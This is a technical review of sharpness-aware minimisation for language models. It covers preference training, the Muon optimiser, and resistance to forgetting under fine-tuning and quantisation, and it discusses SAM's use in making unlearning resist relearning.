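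The difference between a penalty's value and its effect on the weights explains much of the conflict. The Gauss–Newton trace equals the average squared length of the gradient when labels are drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Dauphin and colleagues computed the penalty by drawing such labels and treating them as fixed. The effects of changes in r then cancel on average over the possible labels, leaving only the effects of changes in the Jacobian. Their penalty therefore affected the weights through second derivatives of the logits, much as Functional-SAM does, and did not systematically reward confidence.

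This may not be why the penalty worked. Letting gradients pass through the random draw by an approximate method gave similar results, even though it should reopen the confidence route at least in part.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence for the functional route. It penalised the length of the gradient, as SAM approximately does when ρ is small. The update for this penalty contains Gg and Fg, and F depends on the second derivative of the activation function. That derivative is zero for a ReLU wherever it is defined, while GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, has a useful second derivative. Without the penalty, both kinds of network reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose for GELU up to a strength of 0.1 and fell for ReLU.

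Dauphin and colleagues then changed only the second derivative that the software used for each activation function. Giving ReLU an artificial one raised its accuracy nearly to GELU's level, and setting GELU's to zero made it perform about as badly as ReLU. Without this source of functional information, the penalty did harm, as SAM did in language models where the logit route dominated. SAM itself works with both activation functions, probably because it takes a step of finite length and so picks up changes in slope that a second derivative at a single point misses.

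### Perturbing the output layer in preference training

Acting on the logits can also be useful. Luo and colleagues applied SAM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a pretrained language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A known side effect, called the squeezing effect, is that the preferred response can also become less likely, as probability moves to whatever output was already most likely under the model.

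Their analysis treats the features that enter the last layer as fixed. The logits are then linear in the weights, so the functional part is zero and SAM can act only through r. They split r along the eigenvectors of S. One training step multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by

1 − ημ(λ + cλ²)

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the feature vector, and c is proportional to ρ. With ημ = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and c = 1, the factor for a preferred response is 0.925, compared with 0.95 without SAM, so its error shrinks faster.

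For a rejected response, training increases the loss, which is equivalent to using a negative learning rate η. Without SAM, the factor is 1.05, so the component grows, and it grows fastest where λ is large. Luo and colleagues attribute the squeezing effect to this growth. Using SAM with the sign of ρ also reversed reduces the factor to 1.025. Standard DPO code puts the minus sign in the loss rather than in the learning rate, so the same positive ρ works for both chosen and rejected responses.

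The method, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6 per cent of the trainable weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8 per cent in Mistral-7B. It needs only one full pass through the network and adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time. The table shows how often another language model rated Pythia's responses above those of the model before DPO or above the human-preferred responses in the data.

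| Win rate (%) | ρ = 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, against the earlier model | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 65.5 |
| Dialogue, against preferred responses | 56.4 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 56.3 |
| Summaries, against the earlier model | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 84.3 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, against preferred responses | 34.8 | 34.0 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 29.3 |

Logits-SAM beat plain DPO in all four comparisons only at ρ = 0.0001. At ρ = 0.01 it did worse in all four, though only slightly in one. The reported gains therefore depend on choosing ρ well, and they may be somewhat inflated if Luo and colleagues chose ρ using the same win rates. Logits-SAM also improved two variants of DPO, and it raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0 to 23.1 per cent.

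For Mistral-7B, the trace of the Hessian fell by 11 per cent and the trace with respect to the logits by 5 per cent. Training loss stayed close to that of ordinary DPO, while the loss on held-out preferences fell. By the test for a Goodhart failure, flatness may have helped here. But sharpness fell only slightly, and the analysis attributes the benefit to how errors grow during training rather than to the flatness of the final model.

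Logits-SAM also affects more than the logits. In a real model, the gradient for every earlier layer passes through the output layer, so perturbing that layer changes part of the Jacobian too. Springer and colleagues' simplified SAM, which also perturbed only the last layer, worked through changes to both the logits and the Jacobian. The logits-SAM experiments do not separate the two effects.

### SAM with Muon

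AdamW is no longer the only serious baseline, because developers have used Muon, a newer optimiser, to pretrain large open-weight models. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, then replaces that average with the nearest matrix whose singular values are all 1. For example, a diagonal average with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes an update with entries 1 and 1, so the weights move as far in weak directions as in strong ones. Several papers from 2026 add SAM to Muon, but they disagree about whether this helps language models.

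The results for images are favourable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the same equalising step to SAM's perturbation. On ImageNet, using this perturbation with Muon gave the best accuracy of the combinations the paper tested, 80.23 per cent for a small vision transformer and 78.55 per cent for a ResNet-50. The perturbation was much less effective with AdamW or ordinary gradient descent. This fits the idea behind preconditioned SAM that the perturbation should suit the optimiser that takes the step.

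Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried this perturbation on language models in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. They started from the released weights of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Pythia-70M, and continued pretraining on educational web text. They also built SOMA, which needs less compute because it reuses the previous step's gradient to choose the perturbation. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, averaged over three runs.

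| Training | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 23.12 | 34.03 |
| AdamW with SAM | 23.12 | 33.80 |
| Muon | 22.96 | 33.60 |
| Muon with equalised SAM perturbation | 23.09 | 33.65 |
| SOMA | 22.95 | 33.66 |

With Muon, SAM did not improve either model and made GPT-2 small slightly worse, and the two-gradient version also took more than twice as long per epoch on GPT-2 small. On a small CIFAR-10 network, SAM improved accuracy from 87.27 to 87.63 per cent, so Geetika and colleagues suggest that the drop in performance is specific to language models. They were more interested in whether SAM protects models during later fine-tuning and compression, which validation loss during pretraining does not measure.

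The AdamW results are a mild exception to Singh and colleagues' finding. SAM left GPT-2 small unchanged and improved Pythia-70M by 0.23, which is about ten times the variation between runs but less than 0.01 in loss. Both models had already completed a full pretraining run, so SAM acted only on the last stage.

Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, report that adding SAM did improve Muon's validation loss when training a 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch. They tested two methods. MuSAM perturbs the weights along the current batch's gradient, as SAM does, while MoMuSAM uses Muon's running average of gradients and so needs only one gradient per step. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 74.18 per cent with Muon, 74.62 with MuSAM and 75.14 with MoMuSAM. In their curvature measurements, λmax fell from 30.21 with Muon to 8.71 with MuSAM and 5.55 with MoMuSAM.

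It is unclear how much of this comes from the perturbation. Zhai and colleagues tuned the baselines by search, but set the radius, learning rate and momentum of their own methods with formulas from their theory. For a run of 10,000 steps, the formulas give a radius of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.99. The radius is far smaller than is usual for SAM, and a difference in learning rate or momentum alone could have changed both λmax and the loss. Zhai and colleagues repeated the image experiments with ten random seeds, but reported no variation between runs for the language result.

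The direction of the perturbation may also matter. MoMuSAM moves the weights along the running average of the gradient, back towards their earlier values. When Geetika and colleagues tested the opposite direction, early training sped up, but GPT-2 small's final perplexity didn't change and Pythia-70M's rose to 35.11.

### Whether Functional-SAM closes every route

Functional-SAM removes the logit route from the update, but it can still lower sharpness by rescaling the weights. In the two-weight model, the logit route keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, as ordinary training with tiny steps does, because it only multiplies the whole gradient by a number. Under Functional-SAM, the difference shrinks at the rate

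2ρ(1 − p)(w₁² − w₂²)/‖w‖

where p is the probability of the correct class. The rebalancing that Li and colleagues found in SAM therefore comes entirely from the functional route in this model, and the repair preserves it.

If a network trained with squared loss fits every example exactly, the residual r is zero, so the Functional-SAM gradient is zero however sharp the solution is. Standard SAM recomputes r at the perturbed weights and can still move away. All of the curvature at such a solution comes from the Gauss–Newton term, which Functional-SAM was designed to ignore. Functional-SAM is therefore a fix for models that cannot fit their data exactly, such as language models, and could remove a useful effect in image networks that can. It also gives no protection against the memorising networks that Wen and colleagues constructed, which fit the training set exactly.

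SAM can fail for reasons unrelated to which part of the Hessian it reduces. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) proved that SAM can converge to points that do not minimise the original loss, and observed this in experiments. According to the paper's plain-language summary, this happens when the perturbation is too large.

Functional-SAM can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose both weights in the two-weight model start at 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The perturbation moves each to about −0.02, which reverses the sign of the Jacobian. Ordinary training would increase both weights and learn the correct class, but Functional-SAM shrinks them towards zero, where the model gives each class a probability of one half.

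## Fine-tuning and quantisation after sharpness-aware pretraining

Although SAM did not lower validation loss in pretraining, it can help a language model keep its abilities when the weights change later. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on smaller datasets to teach it new tasks, and many also quantise it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Both operations change the weights and can damage what the model has already learned. Developers therefore want a model whose loss rises little when its weights change, which is close to what low sharpness means.

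The main evidence is *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that models pretrained with SAM usually lost less of their earlier ability after fine-tuning and quantisation, even when they started out slightly worse.

### Why curvature affects the damage

Let w be the pretrained weights, Δ the later change to them and L the loss on pretraining text. For a small change,

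L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

After long pretraining the gradient is small, so changing the weights by Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. This equals ½‖Δ‖²κ, so the increase depends on how far the weights move, ‖Δ‖, and on the curvature κ in that direction.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of two models by the same vector Δ, of length 2. If the curvature along Δ is 0.25 in one model and 0.05 in the other, the loss rises by ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the first and by ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.1 in the second. The second model could still have a λmax of 100, provided that fine-tuning does not move the weights along the corresponding eigenvector.

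Quantisation produces a different kind of Δ. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.15 to 0.15, a weight of 0.037 is rounded to 0.03, a change of 0.007. Nearly every weight moves a little, much as it would under random noise, so average curvature should matter more than λmax. Small-batch SAM is thought to lower average curvature.

The rescaling argument also has less force here, because fine-tuning acts on the weights themselves. In the earlier model that multiplies its input by two weights, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Adding 0.05 to each weight changes their product from 1 to 1.10 in the balanced version and to 1.51 in the unbalanced one, so balancing the weights protects against changes of a fixed size. Raising every weight by 5 per cent changes the product to 1.10 in both versions, so balancing does not help when errors are proportional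 to the weights. Quantisation errors are closer to these proportional errors, because the common methods fit the spacing of the allowed values to the size of the weights in each small block.

### Less forgetting in small models

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or SAM. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, so the comparison favours AdamW. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets: StarCoder (computer code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (following instructions) and MusicPile (music).

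A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, so a fair comparison has to hold the new learning constant. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each model at many learning rates, then compared the pretraining loss of models that had reached the same loss on the new data.

In the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW but by only 0.1 with SAM. These rises are equivalent to perplexity increases of 65 per cent for AdamW and 11 per cent for SAM. SAM's benefit was also large on MusicPile. It was smallest on Tülu-3, probably because that dataset is more like the pretraining text.

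SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) had described "catastrophic overtraining", in which further pretraining improves the base model but makes the fine-tuned model worse. On several datasets, Watts and colleagues saw this in their AdamW models but not in their SAM models, at least with the amounts of pretraining text they tried.

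SAM models forgot less during fine-tuning than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM doesn't help only by training more slowly, which would act like stopping AdamW early. SAM also used about twice the computation per token, but training AdamW on twice as much text would probably not have closed the gap, since its models became more fragile with longer training.

Pretraining with SAM also added to the benefit of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. When fine-tuned with this method, models pretrained with SAM had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than those pretrained with AdamW.

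The results for quantisation were similar. After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the 60-million-weight model's loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. After much longer pretraining, the increase was two to three times as large with AdamW as with SAM. Random noise added to the weights also did less damage to the SAM models. Watts and colleagues scaled this noise to the size of each layer's weights, so rescaling whole layers could not alone explain SAM's advantage.

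### Using SAM only at the end of pretraining

As the image experiments suggested, SAM may be needed only late in training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that using SAM for only the last few epochs gave nearly the same flatness and generalisation as using it throughout.

Watts and colleagues found that switching to SAM late in training also worked for language models. They trained a 60-million-weight model with AdamW and used SAM for the last 10 per cent of training, while the learning rate was falling. This gave much of the benefit of full SAM training for both fine-tuning and quantisation, and added about 10 per cent to the computation instead of about 100 per cent.

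Watts and colleagues then tried this on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that its developers had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on a further 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before any fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged 42.9 across ten benchmarks, slightly below the AdamW version's 43.2.

Watts and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on four datasets and compared how far the benchmark average fell at a similar fine-tuning loss. With SAM, the fall was 31 per cent smaller on MetaMath (a set of mathematical problems), 22 per cent smaller on StackMathQA and 35 per cent smaller on Tülu-3. They found no improvement on MusicPile and do not know why, since that dataset had shown one of the largest benefits in the small models.

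After 4-bit quantisation, the SAM version lost 40 per cent less performance. Most of this difference comes from one of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems.

| Model | All ten benchmarks, before / after | GSM8K, before / after | Other nine, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 / 38.9 | 44.0 / 21.6 | 43.1 / 40.8 |
| SAM | 42.9 / 40.6 | 42.5 / 35.2 | 43.0 / 41.2 |

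The 40 per cent figure measures both models' falls from AdamW's starting score of 43.2, which slightly understates SAM's benefit. Measured the same way, SAM reduces the fall across the other nine benchmarks by only about 17 per cent. GSM8K's word problems take several steps to solve, and one error can spoil the answer, so the benchmark may be unusually sensitive to small disturbances. The result matters to anyone who wants a quantised model for mathematics, but it does not show a 40 per cent benefit across all abilities.

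### Larger learning rates and shorter annealing

Raising the peak learning rate gave similar benefits without SAM. This consistently reduced forgetting on StarCoder at a given fine-tuning loss, even when it made the base model worse. It also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation, up to a learning rate ten times the best one for pretraining loss.

Annealing is the period at the end of training when the learning rate falls. Watts and colleagues got the lowest pretraining loss when annealing lasted for 20 per cent of training, but the least forgetting at 5 per cent, the shortest period they tried. Both findings are consistent with the stability limit on curvature, which rises as the learning rate falls.

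Much larger models also become fragile during annealing. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of saved checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens at a fixed learning rate, then rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, even though the unquantised model's loss improved.

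Smaller experiments help to separate the effect of curvature from the effect of how far quantisation moves the weights. Quantisation moved the weights further in models trained with larger learning rates, yet it damaged those models less because the surrounding region was flatter. During annealing, the trace of the Hessian rose closely in step with the damage from quantisation.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute the view that longer training itself makes quantisation more harmful. They trained models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens and found that quantisation did similar damage after annealing. They argue that earlier studies confused the effect of more data with that of the learning-rate schedule. The same problem may affect the trend Watts and colleagues found. For their 60-million-weight model, they lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192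 billion, so some of the growing fragility could come from the lower rate. Their comparison of SAM with AdamW avoids this problem because both used the same rate.

Weight averaging is another alternative to SAM. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent checkpoints. At full precision, the averaged model was worse than models trained with learning-rate annealing, but after 3-bit quantisation it had a lower loss than any of them.

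Developers want a fine-tuned model to do well on new tasks as well as retain its old abilities. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured performance after fine-tuning in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Without annealing, validation loss after pretraining was higher by 0.07 and 0.13, respectively. After fine-tuning, these models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models pretrained with annealing.

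The annealed models had a Hessian trace two to three times as high, and a higher trace correlated with a lower score after fine-tuning (−0.71). But this correlation comes from only a handful of schedules, and the learning rate could cause both low sharpness and good fine-tuning. The SAM experiment on OLMo-2-1B is better evidence that flatness matters, because Watts and colleagues changed only the optimiser, not the schedule.

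### Whether lower curvature explains the benefit

Watts and colleagues also tested their explanation by calculating ½ΔᵀHΔ for each StarCoder run from the actual change in the weights and comparing it with the measured rise in pretraining loss. The estimate usually overstated the damage. This happens when the loss rises steeply at first and then more slowly. For example, the function 1 − cos x has a curvature of 1 at x = 0, so the estimate at x = 2 is 2, but the true value is about 1.4.

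The estimate can therefore serve as a rough upper limit on forgetting. It was most accurate for SAM models, shorter pretraining and small fine-tuning learning rates. It was least accurate for AdamW models after long pretraining, which is where SAM helped most. This means the estimate is better at explaining why SAM reduced forgetting on StarCoder than at explaining the size of the reduction, from 0.5 to 0.1.

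They then measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. It was consistently lower in the SAM models and rose more slowly as pretraining continued. Larger peak learning rates also lowered it. The check matters because SAM computes its perturbation from the pretraining text, without using the later task, so it could have flattened directions that fine-tuning never uses.

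Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM helps by flattening these directions, not by making fine-tuning move the weights less. The lower curvature supports the first part of this claim. Testing the second part requires comparing the lengths of Δ, because curvature per unit of distance doesn't measure how far the weights moved. The direction of Δ also depends on the model that fine-tuning starts from, so the measured curvature is not a property of the base model alone.

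### Keeping removed knowledge out of a model

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private information, copyrighted text or dangerous technical material, while keeping its other abilities. The removal is often shallow, and a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM to make the removal last. Unlearning minimises a forget loss, which is low when the model no longer has the unwanted knowledge, plus a retain loss for everything else. Fan and colleagues applied SAM only to the forget loss:

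max{L_forget(w + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} + λL_retain(w)

The perturbation δ represents later training meant to restore the knowledge. As with fine-tuning, tolerance of weight changes is nearly the goal itself, but here the aim is to keep the knowledge out of the model.

Unlearning with SAM was more durable than ordinary unlearning in all the main comparisons, including when later training used unrelated data. SAM had little effect on general ability. Random perturbations, weight averaging and direct curvature penalties also helped, though usually less. SAM's advantage shrank when later training used more of the removed material. It also depended on the radius ρ, since a very small radius gave little protection and a very large one interfered with the unlearning.

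*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports that SAM made removal more durable, although this was not its main focus. But *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model that had unlearned with SAM collapsed catastrophically under later training. The collapse may well keep the model from recovering the removed knowledge, but this is not useful protection because the model is broken.

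Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They retrained models on some of the facts the models had been made to unlearn, then tested whether other removed facts came back. SAM reduced this recovery slightly and inconsistently, and the improvement often came with a loss of general ability.

Xiao and colleagues argue that, in unlearning, the direction of the change matters more than the smoothness of the loss. A model's internal activations vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, which many examples share, so later training on a few examples can reverse the change for all of them. Changes in the weak directions are more specific to each example and harder to reverse. When the researchers removed the strong directions from the unlearning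 objective, later training was less able to restore the knowledge. The best results came from combining this with an existing method that filters the gradients.

Other work suggests that methods besides SAM can make unlearning last. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that simpler optimisers, such as those that use only the sign of each gradient, can make unlearning more robust to later training and quantisation. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) made unlearning last longer by adding terms to the objective, one of which encourages a plateau in the loss. It improved on ordinary unlearning by more than Fan and colleagues had reported for SAM on the same model, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

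### Where flatness and tolerance still differ

SAM's radius is much smaller than most later changes to the weights. Watts and colleagues used ρ = 0.05. In a model with a billion weights, changing each weight by 0.00001 moves the weight vector a distance of about 0.3, and a single fine-tuning step can do this. A rounding error of 0.001 in every weight moves it about 32, more than 600 times the radius. SAM's perturbation follows a steep direction, so equal distances do not mean equal damage. Even so, SAM can help only if the flat region extends well beyond the neighbourhood used in training, and its objective does not guarantee this.

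Low average curvature protects well against random noise, but fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions that depend on the new data and are usually unknown during pretraining. If most directions are flat but fine-tuning moves the weights along one of the few steep ones, the model can still forget a great deal. This might explain the result on MusicPile, but Watts and colleagues have not tested it.

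Their fine-tuning experiments also covered only supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example text, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, preference optimisation or adapters such as LoRA. An adapter restricts Δ to a small set of directions, so average curvature over all the weights could poorly predict the damage the adapter does.

Tolerance to weight changes can also be a drawback. If a model's loss stays low over a wide region, developers may have to move its weights further to correct a false belief or remove unwanted knowledge. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by flattening only the forget loss, but pretraining with SAM flattens the loss on all the training text, including anything developers may later want to remove.

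Developers can measure the damage from quantisation directly instead of relying on sharpness. Quantising a checkpoint and testing it takes far less computation than pretraining, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues recommend doing this routinely when choosing training settings. The effects of fine-tuning are harder to check in advance because a base model may be fine-tuned for more uses than its developers can try.
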